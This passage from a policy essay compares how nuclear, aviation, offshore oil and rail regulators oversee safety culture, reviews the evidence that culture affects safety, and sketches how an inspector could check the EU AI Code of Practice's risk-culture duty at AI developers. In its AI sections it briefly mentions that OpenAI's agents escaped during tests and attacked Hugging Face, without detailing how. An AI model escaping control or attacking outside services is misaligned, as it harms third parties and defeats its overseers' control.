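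On 25 March the commissioners approved a much larger set of cuts. Together with earlier changes, these reduce direct inspection by 38%, from about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site. The NRC's staff had proposed ending the team inspection that examines how each plant finds and fixes its problems. They noted in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that none of the 12 White findings made under that procedure in ten years had come from the team. The commissioners kept the team but cut it from four people to two, and it will visit every three years instead of every two. It will look only at the corrective action programme, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The procedure had also covered whether plant workers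 felt free to raise concerns, so the narrower scope seems to remove a regular check on that.

The staff also recommended spending fewer hours on checks for boric acid corrosion, the kind that ate through the lid at Davis-Besse. They cited a survey of inspectors and the industry's performance.

The plants' improved safety record is a reasonable argument for inspecting them less. The number of events that could have led to a serious accident has fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns per plant each year have roughly halved since the early 2000s. But the plants achieved that record under the old level of inspection, and NRC staff conceded that they could not calculate how many hours of inspection the agency needs. Davis-Besse also had good ratings until workers found the hole. According to Morgan Lewis, NRC staff will be able to change the oversight process without a commissioners'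 vote, and the notes informing the commissioners are not always public. Further cuts to the oversight of culture could therefore attract little attention.

### The international nuclear standard

The IAEA uses stronger language than the NRC. Its 2016 standard on leadership and management for safety states that everyone in a nuclear organisation, "from senior managers downwards", shall foster a strong culture for safety. It also requires senior managers to commission regular assessments of that culture, some by independent assessors. The standard binds governments only if they adopt it, though many base their nuclear rules on IAEA standards.

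When a rule requires assessments of safety culture, an inspector can ask for the last one, see who carried it out and check what managers did about the results. She has no comparable way to establish whether a shift supervisor fosters a strong culture. The IAEA advises national regulators against writing detailed rules about culture, which managers could follow to the letter while pressing their staff to hurry.

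### Aviation: the company must look for its own hazards

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires airlines to have a safety management system. Congress ordered this requirement after a regional airliner crashed near Buffalo, New York, in 2009, killing 50 people. The FAA issued the rule in 2015 as Part 5 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

Under Part 5, an airline must write a safety policy and have its accountable executive sign it. The policy must set safety objectives, commit the company to providing the necessary resources, and list what employees have to report. It must also define unacceptable behaviour and the conditions for disciplinary action. The rule comes close to requiring a just culture, in which people are not punished for honest mistakes they report but are punished for recklessness and deliberate violations. But the FAA lets each company decide which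 behaviour to punish, as long as staff can read the policy in advance.

The central duty is to analyse hazards before making a change. If an airline wants to cut the time its aircraft spend at the gate from 50 minutes to 35, it must work out what could go wrong, such as a rushed refuelling check. It must then estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, decide whether the risk is acceptable, design controls if it isn't, and monitor whether those controls work. Part 5 also requires training for everyone with a role in the safety management system, and a confidential way for employees to report hazards and suggest solutions.

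The airline must keep its risk assessments for as long as the controls remain relevant, and its monitoring results for at least five years. An inspector can use these records to trace a hazard that a mechanic reported through the assessment to the new procedure and training. If a step is missing from the records, the FAA can fine the airline or suspend its certificate, although since 2015 it has preferred to agree on corrections when a company made an honest mistake and is willing to fix it.

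In 2024 the FAA extended Part 5 to charter airlines, air tour operators, and manufacturers that both design and build an aircraft, engine or propeller. Congress had ordered the extension to manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Most of the newly covered companies have until May 2027 to comply. The 2024 version adds that employees must be able to use the confidential reporting system "without concern of reprisal". Manufacturers must also send the FAA a summary of these reports every six months, which California's SB 53 does not require of AI developers.

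The new version also requires a code of ethics, covering executives as well as other staff, that makes clear that safety is the organisation's highest priority. This is the closest Part 5 comes to regulating culture. An inspector can confirm that the code exists and that staff have received it, but will find it harder to tell whether managers follow it when production is behind schedule. The FAA discusses safety culture at more length in its advisory circulars, which are not binding.

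### Offshore oil: anyone may stop the work

On 20 April 2010 an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion killed 11 workers, and the well leaked for almost three months. That October the federal offshore regulator made safety management systems compulsory. Its successor, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), strengthened the rule in April 2013.

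An offshore operator must analyse the hazards of its facilities, manage changes to equipment and staffing, write operating procedures and investigate incidents. Since the 2013 revision of the rules, it must also give everyone on the facility, including contractors, the authority to stop work "without fear of reprisal" when there is an imminent risk of death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives an order to stop must obey immediately. Work can resume only when the person with ultimate authority on the facility decides that the danger has passed, and that decision must be recorded in writing. The operator must cover stop-work authority in orientation for new staff and again at safety meetings.

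The rule regulates an attitude in an unusually concrete way, by requiring a supervisor to stop work when a junior worker challenges him and to leave any argument until afterwards. It does not assess whether junior workers feel able to make that challenge. The written record also shows who restarted the work, a detail missing from OpenAI's account of its July 2026 tests.

Stop-work authority has limits, though. BP, which was in charge of the well, and Transocean, which owned the rig, both had stop-work policies before the blowout. On the last evening the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for abnormal readings from a pressure test, so nobody saw a reason to stop work. The rule also applies only to imminent danger. A worker at Davis-Besse who was worried about rust in the filters could not have relied on such a rule, because the corrosion took years.

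BSEE relies heavily on auditors to check compliance. Every three years, a team led by an accredited outside body must audit each operator's system, and the operator must send BSEE the report and a plan to correct any faults. BSEE can also inspect facilities itself or order an extra audit. If the system falls short, BSEE can issue a notice of noncompliance, impose fines or begin proceedings to disqualify the company from operating offshore.

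Five weeks after it strengthened the rule, BSEE published a policy statement listing nine characteristics of safety culture, which closely follow the NRC's traits. Like the NRC's statement, it is not binding. BSEE issued both the rule and the statement in response to the same disaster, but had decided that it could only encourage companies to value safety, even though it could order them to let workers stop a job.

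### Can the law go further?

American regulators have a good reason for drawing the line there. A company should be able to know in advance what would break the law, and an inspector needs evidence that would hold up on appeal. A finding that a crew restarted work without a written decision meets both conditions. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether managers value safety enough, so a finding that they don't would meet neither. The drawback is that a regulator may not step in at a company with a poor culture and tidy records until something goes wrong.

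European rail law is the best counterexample, because its safety culture duties are binding. The EU's 2016 directive on railway safety requires train operators and the companies that run the tracks to promote "a culture of mutual trust, confidence and learning" through their safety management systems. A 2018 European Commission regulation also requires them to have a strategy for continually improving their safety culture, and to use expertise and recognised methods to identify and address behavioural problems. A train operator cannot run without a safety certificate. Norway also legally requires its offshore oil companies to promote a good safety culture.

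The EU rules show that a legislature can write culture into law, but they do not set a standard that the culture must reach. An authority would find it hard to withdraw a certificate merely because a company's staff distrusted their managers, but it can enforce the duty to investigate and respond. This is management-based regulation applied to culture, and it requires more than the American rules do. For example, if a railway's own survey finds that drivers at one depot hide their mistakes, an inspector can ask to see the survey and what the managers changed because of it. If they changed nothing, the railway will struggle to show that it has complied, and the inspector can conclude this without measuring anyone's attitude.

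## Has regulating safety culture made those industries safer?

Nobody has shown that regulating safety culture has made these industries safer. Researchers would have to show that companies with a better safety culture have fewer accidents, and that regulation can improve a company's culture. Both require measuring culture, which is hard. There is reasonable evidence that culture and safety are correlated, but much less that one causes the other. The evidence on regulation comes mostly from Norway, where researchers asked regulators and managers what they thought a legal duty had achieved.

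### Can anyone measure a safety culture?

Most researchers try to measure safety culture with a questionnaire. They ask staff how strongly they agree with statements such as "nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" and average the answers. Strictly speaking, this measures safety climate, which the researchers hope reflects the underlying culture.

Safety culture questionnaires can miss problems. The safety researcher Stian Antonsen surveyed workers on an offshore platform before and after an accident there, and interviewed more than 150 people on the platform and at the company's headquarters. Before the accident, staff said that people followed procedures and reported incidents. The later evidence showed that they did both considerably less than they had believed. Strauch (2015), in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?*, cites the case as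 a warning about questionnaires.

The workers may have been honest. Antonsen suggested that they had become complacent, and people who share a bad habit may stop noticing it. Staff at Davis-Besse replaced rust-clogged filters for years, and they might also have rated their plant highly.

Questionnaires are also less reliable for small groups. The group that shares a culture may be a single maintenance crew of a dozen people, too few for chance differences between individuals to average out. A company-wide average avoids that problem but can hide one crew that skips its checks.

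Working alongside employees reveals more. Walker, a researcher, took temporary jobs at a grain company over two years and saw that the men either ignored the company's safety specialist at his monthly meetings or openly challenged the company's ideas about safety. No regulator could do this at every company it oversees.

Strauch, who worked at the American agency that investigates transport accidents, proposes that investigators examine a company's decisions after an accident and infer its culture from them. An investigator can establish that managers knew about a fault and put off the repair, without measuring anyone's values. The drawback is that someone may already have died by then. A regulator could apply the same method to near misses, if it hears about them.

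### Do plants with a better culture run more safely?

The most thorough test comes from American nuclear power. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) surveyed workers at 63 nuclear sites in the summer of 2010, 97% of those then operating. Two of the three researchers worked for the NRC and the other for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry runs to improve its own performance. The researchers invited about 100 randomly selected people at each site and received 2,876 usable responses, a little under half the number invited.

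The final questionnaire had 60 statements on nine aspects of culture, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns and a questioning attitude. Staff rated each statement from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.61, between "somewhat agree" and "agree".

Morrow and colleagues then compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance, first in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation can run from −1 to 1, and a negative one here means that sites with better scores had fewer problems. These are the results for eight of the measures, with an asterisk where the correlation was statistically significant:

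| Measure of performance | Same year (2010) | A year later (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings tagged with a cultural cause | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
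| Rate of worker injuries | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. For emergency shutdowns in 2010, the correlation of −0.37 squares to about 0.14, so differences in survey scores account for about 14% of the variation in shutdown rates between sites. The rest is due to other factors, such as the age of the equipment or luck. For shutdowns a year later, survey scores account for 7%. If both measures followed a bell curve, a site with an above-average score would have had about a 62% chance of fewer shutdowns than average in 2010. An inspector could use that to decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for penalising anyone.

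The link is probably real. Across all eleven measures and both years, 13 of the 22 correlations with the overall score were significant, when chance would have produced about one. But only three measures were significant in both years. The worker injury rate, one of the most common measures of workplace safety, was not significant in either. A plant can apparently be good at preventing worker injuries without being good at running its reactor.

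The study also reports that the nine aspects of culture together explained 23–52% of the variation in most of the 2010 measures. Those figures overstate how much the survey explains, because nine factors will fit 63 sites fairly well even if some are irrelevant. After the standard adjustment for this, the figure for shutdowns falls from 24% to 12% in 2010, and from 20% to 6% in 2011.

None of this establishes that a good culture prevents shutdowns. Shutdowns could instead lower the culture score. Suppose a pump fails in April and the reactor shuts down twice. The staff work weekends to repair the pump and hear that managers had put off replacing it, so in the June survey they give their managers low marks for commitment to safety. A third factor, such as an owner short of money, could also damage both the equipment and morale.

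The results from 2011 help a little, since a shutdown in 2011 cannot have affected an answer given in 2010. But a site with an unreliable pump in 2010 may well still have had it in 2011, and Morrow and colleagues did not adjust the 2011 results for each site's performance in 2010. They say that a single survey cannot support conclusions about cause. Some of the performance measures are also partly judgements about culture, because NRC inspectors choose which findings to tag with a cultural cause.

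Studies of other industries have found links of similar strength. A 2006 meta-analysis by Clarke, cited by Morrow and colleagues, pooled earlier studies of safety climate and accidents at work. It found fewer accidents where the climate was better. The average correlation had a strength of 0.22 in the 25 studies that compared climate with past accidents, and 0.35 in the six that followed workers after the survey. If the link arose only because accidents led workers to rate the climate worse, it should have been stronger in the studies of past accidents, so Clarke's result is some evidence against reverse causation. Six studies are not many, though, and most research of this kind counts injuries to workers. Strauch found few studies that linked culture to the prevention of operational accidents such as explosions, crashes and meltdowns.

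Even if safety culture scores correlated perfectly with safety, a regulator could not use the correlation alone to decide what score to require. Morrow and colleagues note that there is no established threshold between healthy and unhealthy safety cultures, and that organisations with quite different cultures may be equally safe.

### Norway orders its oil companies to have a sound culture

In 2002 Norway's offshore safety regulator, the Petroleum Safety Authority, added safety culture to its binding rules. Companies had to "encourage and promote a sound health, environment and safety culture" that would help everyone in the industry take responsibility for safety. Norwegian offshore rules usually set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, and the Authority followed that approach in a booklet explaining that each company should define a sound culture for itself.

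The Authority wanted companies to examine how the whole organisation affected safety, including decisions at headquarters that seemed unrelated to it. Many companies instead hired consultants, who sold them staff surveys and campaigns to change front-line workers' behaviour. Some of the campaigns involved personal safety contracts or T-shirts with the words "I am responsible for safety here". *Regulating the Intangible. Searching for Safety Culture in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry*, a study of what the rule achieved, reports that one official had expected the rule to become "food for the consultants" and felt he had been proved right.

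The American nuclear survey suggests that the T-shirts addressed the wrong part of safety culture. Of the nine aspects it covered, personal responsibility had the weakest connection with how well a plant ran. Workers gave it an average of 6.54 out of 7, because almost everyone agrees that they ought to speak up about safety. Their views of management varied much more. In *Why ‘safety cultures’ don’t work*, Andrew Hopkins, who writes about industrial disasters, criticises campaigns to win front-line "hearts and minds". He wants oil and gas companies to identify and eliminate the obvious precursors of catastrophe, with firm leadership from the top.

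The Authority was surprised by the companies' response and rewrote the rule. It removed the word "everyone" and required companies to encourage a sound culture "through continuous work to reduce risk". It hoped these changes would steer companies away from programmes about individual attitudes.

It also made a practice of not using the rule as the legal basis for orders. One investigation team considered it but decided against it. An official with an engineering background, who had taken a long time to see the point of the rule, said he could now defend it "from here to eternity" but hoped the Authority would never base a decision on it. Norway's duty is therefore binding, but the regulator has treated it much like the NRC's policy statement.

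### What the Norwegian study can and cannot tell us

The researchers interviewed eight people from the Authority and 13 from the industry, focusing on culture programmes at three oil companies. They concluded that the rule could have positive effects on both the companies and the regulator.

The change at the regulator is the more convincing of the two. Most of the Authority's staff were engineers, and many had found culture too vague to inspect. Some of their colleagues feared they would turn it into a checklist. Interviewees said the engineers gradually began to consider how an organisation's habits and pressures had contributed to an accident. Inspectors also began asking top managers what information they had at hand to show how safety was really going, and found that the managers fell back on monthly accident statistics.

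The rule's effects on companies are harder to determine because some might have run the same culture programmes without it. Some company interviewees did not see their programmes as a response to the rule, which they said had only reinforced discussions they were already having.

These are perceived effects, and the interviewees had reasons to be generous. The officials had spent years defending a controversial rule, and the company staff could speak about programmes their own employers had paid for. They were also looking back over a decade or so, and colleagues tend to settle on a shared version of events in that time. The researchers interviewed no front-line workers, although a driller is much more likely than even a sincere manager to know whether crews now feel free to stop a job.

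The study did not compare accident or near-miss rates before and after 2002. It also acknowledges that enthusiasm for safety culture may have diverted attention from design and technical safety. The evidence therefore shows that some regulators and managers found the rule useful, but not whether it prevented any gas leaks.

### Why accident records would not settle the matter either

Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether a rule works, since a country might go ten years without a blowout even under a useless one. Norway's rule also applied to the whole industry at once, which left no similar group of exempt companies for comparison.

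The American nuclear industry has improved since 2000, but the causes are hard to separate because the NRC's cultural tags were only one of several changes in that period. In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance*, the industry's trade association, NEI, credits a strong safety culture at the companies, an independent regulator, the industry's own institute, and the NRC's decision to concentrate on the biggest risks. NEI is inclined to praise its members, but its list is plausible, and nobody has worked out how much each item contributed.

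Counting near misses would give researchers more data, but a rise in the count could mean more danger or more honest reporting. Researchers would do better to count events that nobody can hide, such as emergency shutdowns, and to compare similar companies that became subject to a duty at different times.

Such research would also need to look at how a culture changes. PNNL, an American government laboratory, reviewed the literature for the NRC on how to evaluate attempts to improve safety culture. It called for more attention to how organisations create, maintain and strengthen their cultures.

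### Should regulators keep to rules?

Grote and Weichbrodt argued in 2013 that regulators should "stay away from safety culture and stick to rules instead" (quoted in *Regulating the Intangible*). In their view, regulators should not prescribe, monitor or enforce norms and assumptions. They should concentrate on the safety management system, which is easier to see and change.

Their case is strongest when one considers what a regulator can order. An inspector who finds that an airline takes 90 days to answer a mechanic's hazard report can order it to answer within 30. She cannot order the mechanics to think that reporting is worthwhile, but they might come to think so once they start getting answers, so an order that doesn't mention culture could still improve it.

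Kringen, who studied the Norwegian regulator more closely in 2005 and 2006, had doubts about the culture rule. He described it as a strategy that lost momentum, partly because nobody had worked out systematically how it should fit with the existing regulations. He worried that such an ambiguous idea would cause confusion and distract people from more tangible problems. But he also thought the experiment had given people a chance to reflect and encouraged different views on how to improve safety. Karlsen and Valen were harsher, and saw the rule as political rhetoric and "window dressing".

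Defenders of the rule reply that the law already contains many vague duties. Norway's offshore regulations require all activities to be "prudent", and maritime rules require "good seamanship". The comparison is only partly useful, because experts still disagree about how to define safety culture. Sailors have had centuries to agree on what good seamanship involves, and a captain who ignores it can expect other captains to testify against him.

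A stronger defence of a vague duty is that it lets a regulator ask questions that a precise one does not. A rule about valves gives an inspector grounds to question the maintenance manager, while Norway's safety culture rule gave inspectors a legal basis for asking top managers about budgets, contracts and corporate decisions. One official complained that safety staff kept wanting to show their top manager the risk analysis of a valve, when he needed to understand how his own decisions affected safety.

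A regulator could get some of this benefit from a more precise rule, such as one requiring top managers to review certain safety information every quarter and record their decisions. That rule would be easier to enforce. But it would cover only the information its drafters thought to list, whereas a broad duty lets an inspector follow up on whatever she finds.

Rules can also produce a bad safety culture. At SNCF, the French state railway, serious accidents and a high rate of injuries to workers led to a review of the company's approach to safety. Company staff recount in *Safety Cultures, Safety Models* (Gilbert, Journé and colleagues) that the review criticised managers for relying too heavily on compliance with rules and on the supposed benefits of punishment. SNCF had by then been working on the human side of safety for more than 20 years. The case suggests that a regulator who checks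 only for compliance may encourage managers to care only about compliance. It does not refute Grote and Weichbrodt, who were advising regulators, not railway managers.

Norway's approach also depends on trust. Its regulator works closely with companies and trade unions, and companies expect to discuss what a broad rule means. The Norwegian study warns against adopting one rule without the system around it, and contrasts Norway with the United States, which has more prescriptive rules and no tradition of three-way cooperation. An American company facing the same duty might hand it to its lawyers, who would look for the least demanding interpretation. If the regulator had a policy of never issuing orders under the rule, the lawyers would soon learn of it.

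*How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?* (Nævestad, Storesund Hesjevoll and Elvik, 2021) is the broadest review of the subject. It covers several high-risk fields and identifies six relationships that connect regulators with safety behaviour and accidents. A regulator that wants to influence culture has to pay attention to each of them. Norway's early experience shows why, since the Authority sent companies a message about organisations and they passed it on to their workers as one about personal attitudes. However, the review offers only a model of how regulation might work, and a legislature cannot use it to predict how many accidents a new duty would prevent.

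### Boeing had the systems, but staff doubted them

Boeing is the strongest case against relying on formal systems alone. In 2009, when the FAA asked manufacturers about a possible rule on safety management systems, Boeing replied that it supported the principles but expected the benefits for its own safety and compliance "to be small". In 2015 it promised to introduce such a system as part of a settlement with the FAA.

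After the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, Boeing created a permanent safety committee on its board, an online portal for confidential reports, and the post of chief aerospace safety officer. Its board adopted a policy allowing the company to take back bonuses from executives whose misconduct or negligence compromised safety. Boeing also appointed an ombudsperson for the employees who certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. In 2020 the FAA accepted that the safety management system of Boeing's commercial aircraft business met the intent of its rule for airlines.

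Congress ordered an independent expert panel to check how well all this worked. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven staff surveys, and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees. It published its findings in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

Boeing's written procedures matched the international and American standards, but the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and everyone else on safety culture. The procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused employees about their part in the system. People at all levels knew little about the company's safety measurements and struggled to tell them apart. Employees also questioned whether they could use the reporting channels openly and without retaliation.

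The panel paid special attention to the Boeing employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, because the law requires them to act independently of the company. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, and the panel agreed that this had helped. But the company could still retaliate through decisions on salaries and furloughs, for example by placing an engineer who refused to approve an aircraft near the top of the furlough list.

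The interviews may have understated the problem. Some employees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members felt staff treated the exercise as an audit.

Boeing's safety management system was still voluntary during this period, so the case is not evidence that a legal duty would have failed. It does show how little a regulator learns by checking a system against a standard. The FAA had accepted Boeing's system three years before the panel began, and the panel needed hundreds of long conversations to discover that many employees did not understand or trust it.

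### What has happened at Boeing since

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a plug covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month until October 2025.

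The FAA's investigators found hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's factory in Renton, near Seattle, and at a supplier's plant in Kansas. They also found that a Boeing employee had pressed one of the company's certifying staff to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The certifier had already concluded that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The breaches occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, when the expert panel was asking Boeing's staff about this kind of interference.

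In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million, the legal maximum, and Boeing paid it in January 2026. The public learned of the payment only in September 2026, when Reuters reported it, according to Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who led a Senate investigation into the company, said that Boeing could easily absorb such fines as a cost of doing business. He is surely right about that, but the production cap was a much heavier penalty because it limited how many aircraft Boeing could sell for well over a year.

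The panel had made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone. The FAA agreed with all of them and said it was tracking each one (*Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, FAA, 2024). In July 2026 it gave Boeing back the authority to certify its own 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Werner (2026), in *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe*, treats this as a sign that the company has regained the agency's trust. Boeing is now trying to build aircraft faster, which will put pressure on the same staff. Its safety chief, Don Ruhmann, has promised to stay close to the production line and to protect employees who report concerns, according to *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*.

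In November 2026 the Department of Transportation's inspector general opened an audit of how the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026). The auditors could usefully ask whether the FAA consulted Boeing's certifying staff again before it returned the authority, and whether those staff still thought refusing to approve an aircraft could cost them a pay rise.

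## What would a safety-culture duty require of an AI developer, and who could check it?

The most direct duty on culture in AI law is in the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives seven examples of what this might look like but sets no standard a company must meet. An outsider could check some of the examples from documents, but checking the rest would require talking to staff and comparing their accounts with the company's records, as the expert panel did at Boeing. The European AI Office has been able to investigate developers since August 2026, but its first known inquiries were about other subjects.

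### The seven indicators

The duty is in Measure 8.3 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. Signatories must promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures to ensure that the people who manage a model's risks "take a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The Code lists example indicators of a healthy culture. This table pairs each one with evidence an inspector could request and the question the evidence would leave open.

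| Indicator in the Code | Evidence to request | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Emails and recordings of staff meetings | Whether staff believe them |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Minutes that record objections | How many people kept their objections to themselves |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines | Whether staff have stronger reasons to favour a launch |
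| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The questions, response rate and results | Whether the answers were candid |
| Staff use the internal channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | The log of reports, with dates and outcomes | Whether each response was good enough |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | The notice and the list of recipients | Almost nothing |
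| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Dismissals, demotions and appraisals after reports | The employer's motive |

The annual notice is the easiest indicator to verify and the least informative. Survey results and reporting logs contain more information, but an inspector has to interpret them. Documents provide little evidence of the tone that leaders set. For example, a chief executive could explain the safety framework to all staff and then put pressure on the testing team by asking why it needs another week.

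The Code calls these indicators "examples" and joins them with "and/or", so a company may rely on some of them or on something else. A company can therefore keep its promise without running a staff survey, but cannot be certain it has kept it even if it meets all seven indicators. The Code is more definite about who must be responsible for risk. Measure 8.1 lists specific arrangements and presumes that a company with all of them complies.

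The survey indicator also gives some companies an incentive not to survey their staff. It counts in a company's favour only if staff are comfortable raising concerns, so a company that suspects they aren't would expect an honest survey to produce evidence against it. A duty to run the survey and respond to the results, like the one in European rail law, would remove that incentive.

In October 2026 DG CNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, published a legal analysis of these measures, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. It sets priorities for implementing each measure but gives a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1, on the grounds that it most needs clarification. That is debatable, since Measure 8.1 already tells companies what will satisfy it and Measure 8.3, on culture, does not. However, companies given a checklist for culture would probably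 do only what was on it. The analysis also takes account of *effet utile*, the EU law principle that courts prefer interpretations that give a rule practical effect. Under that principle, a company could hardly claim to promote a healthy culture by sending out a notice once a year.

### What a signature commits a company to

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act also binds companies that did not sign it, such as Meta. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). These duties do not include maintaining a safety culture. A signatory that neglected its culture would break a promise, but the AI Office would probably have to connect the neglect to one of the legal duties before it could fine the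 company. For example, it might show that an incident went unreported because staff were afraid to mention it.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

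Mondaq describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent evaluation and monitoring models after release, and another about copyright and training data, which went to more than 30 companies. Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The two accounts therefore differ on how many companies received the safety questions. Neither mentions questions about culture.

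*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions can easily lead to questions about safety culture, because an investigator who asks how OpenAI's agents escaped will soon ask who noticed first.

The Code's rules on incident reports do little to encourage this. A company must describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause, but the Code defines that analysis mainly in terms of the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and the safeguards that failed. OpenAI could therefore explain in detail why its agents attacked Hugging Face without explaining why an observation made in May had not reached the people in charge in July.

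### What an inspection could look like

Suppose an inspector visits the company from the pathogen example a few months after the launch. The company has 240 people who build, test or secure its models. The inspector has four ways to find out whether they can raise concerns and whether anyone acts on them.

She writes the questions for an anonymous survey herself and asks about events, such as "In the past year, did you notice a safety problem that you did not report?" Of the 180 people who reply, 18 (10%) say yes, including seven of the 20 respondents from the testing team. If testers were no more likely than anyone else to keep quiet, seven or more of the 20 would say yes in only about one survey in 400. Four would have been weak evidence, since chance alone would produce at least four about one time in eight.

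The survey shows her where to look but not what is wrong there. The company could have made the result look better by running the survey itself, just after announcing bonuses, and by asking whether staff "value safety". It could also have left out contractors and people who had recently resigned, or reported one average that included the sales department.

The inspector then privately interviews 25 people, including testers, their managers and several former employees. She asks each to describe the last test result that worried them and what happened next. Three testers independently tell her that a manager calls anyone who asks for more time "not a team player", which a questionnaire would not have revealed.

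A company can interfere with an inspector's interviews by choosing the interviewees, sending a lawyer to sit in or briefing staff beforehand, as some Boeing employees said their legal department had done. The inspector should therefore choose the interviewees herself and interview more people than she needs, so that managers cannot work out who told her what.

One tester mentions the pathogen result, and the inspector follows it through the records. The tester logged it on a Tuesday. Her manager read it the next day and changed "usable help" to "partial help" in his summary. The launch committee saw only the summary. Nobody replied to the tester, and her next appraisal described her as negative. The inspector can therefore identify who made each decision and when, and doesn't have to rely only on an opinion about the company's values.

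Signatories of the Code must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments so that they can show them to the AI Office. But they need not keep this information in one place and may compile it when the AI Office asks, which gives a company a chance to make its account more flattering. A company could also present a concern that it handled well, or encourage managers to discuss difficult results by phone. The inspector is safer choosing a concern she heard about in an interview than one from the company's log. She can also start with an incident and work backwards to the first person who noticed a warning sign. At OpenAI, this would have led her from the July attack to the message board that a team had seen in May.

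Finally, the inspector asks for the original test plans for the last three models, the dates the tests finished and the dates the company approved the launches, and compares the two sets of dates.

| Model | Testing planned | Testing completed before approval | When the company approved the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 42 days | 42 days | 8 days after the final results |
| Second | 42 days | 26 days | 1 day after the final results |
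| Third | 42 days | 15 days | 4 days before the final results |

The shorter testing may have an innocent explanation, such as faster software or a smaller update. But the final results for the third model cannot have influenced a decision the company had already made. The Code requires a full risk assessment before a model goes on the market, so if the third model also went on sale before the results arrived, the inspector may have found a breach of a much firmer commitment than the one on culture.

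A company that expected this comparison could shorten the test plan in advance, move unfinished tests into "post-launch monitoring" or call the launch a preview. The inspector would have to compare successive versions of the plan and ask who removed each test.

The AI Office could probably obtain the records for the last two steps with a request for information. The powers that Help Net Security and Mondaq describe do not include interviewing or surveying a company's staff, so the Office would probably need the company's cooperation to check the first two steps and to ask staff whether the records are accurate.

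### Why staff might not tell a reviewer the truth

Even with full cooperation, employees may withhold or alter what they tell an outsider. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, group the causes of this self-censorship into psychological, organisational and legal ones. Staff may fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or want to protect their pay. They may also worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement, or about creating evidence that the company knew of a danger and did nothing, which could help prove negligence in court.

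The financial motive is especially relevant to AI companies. Homewood and colleagues cite a study which found that employees may act dishonestly as a group when they share a reward, and suggest that a model launch or a rise in the company's value could have the same effect. The evidence comes from other settings, and their paper does not measure how often AI company staff mislead reviewers. But the effect is plausible when equity makes up about half of an engineer's pay.

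Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, credibly private interviews, strong whistleblower protection and clear instructions on what staff may tell reviewers. Anonymity helps staff who are afraid to speak openly, but it doesn't remove a financial motive to give favorable answers. An engineer who expects her shares to double after a launch has a reason to describe the testing as thorough even if nobody can identify her answer.

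They also suggest paying bonuses for compliance and penalising noncompliance. This could backfire if the bonus depends on a good review, because staff would then have another reason to hide problems. A company would do better to reward people for finding problems, as long as it did not punish the team where they found them.

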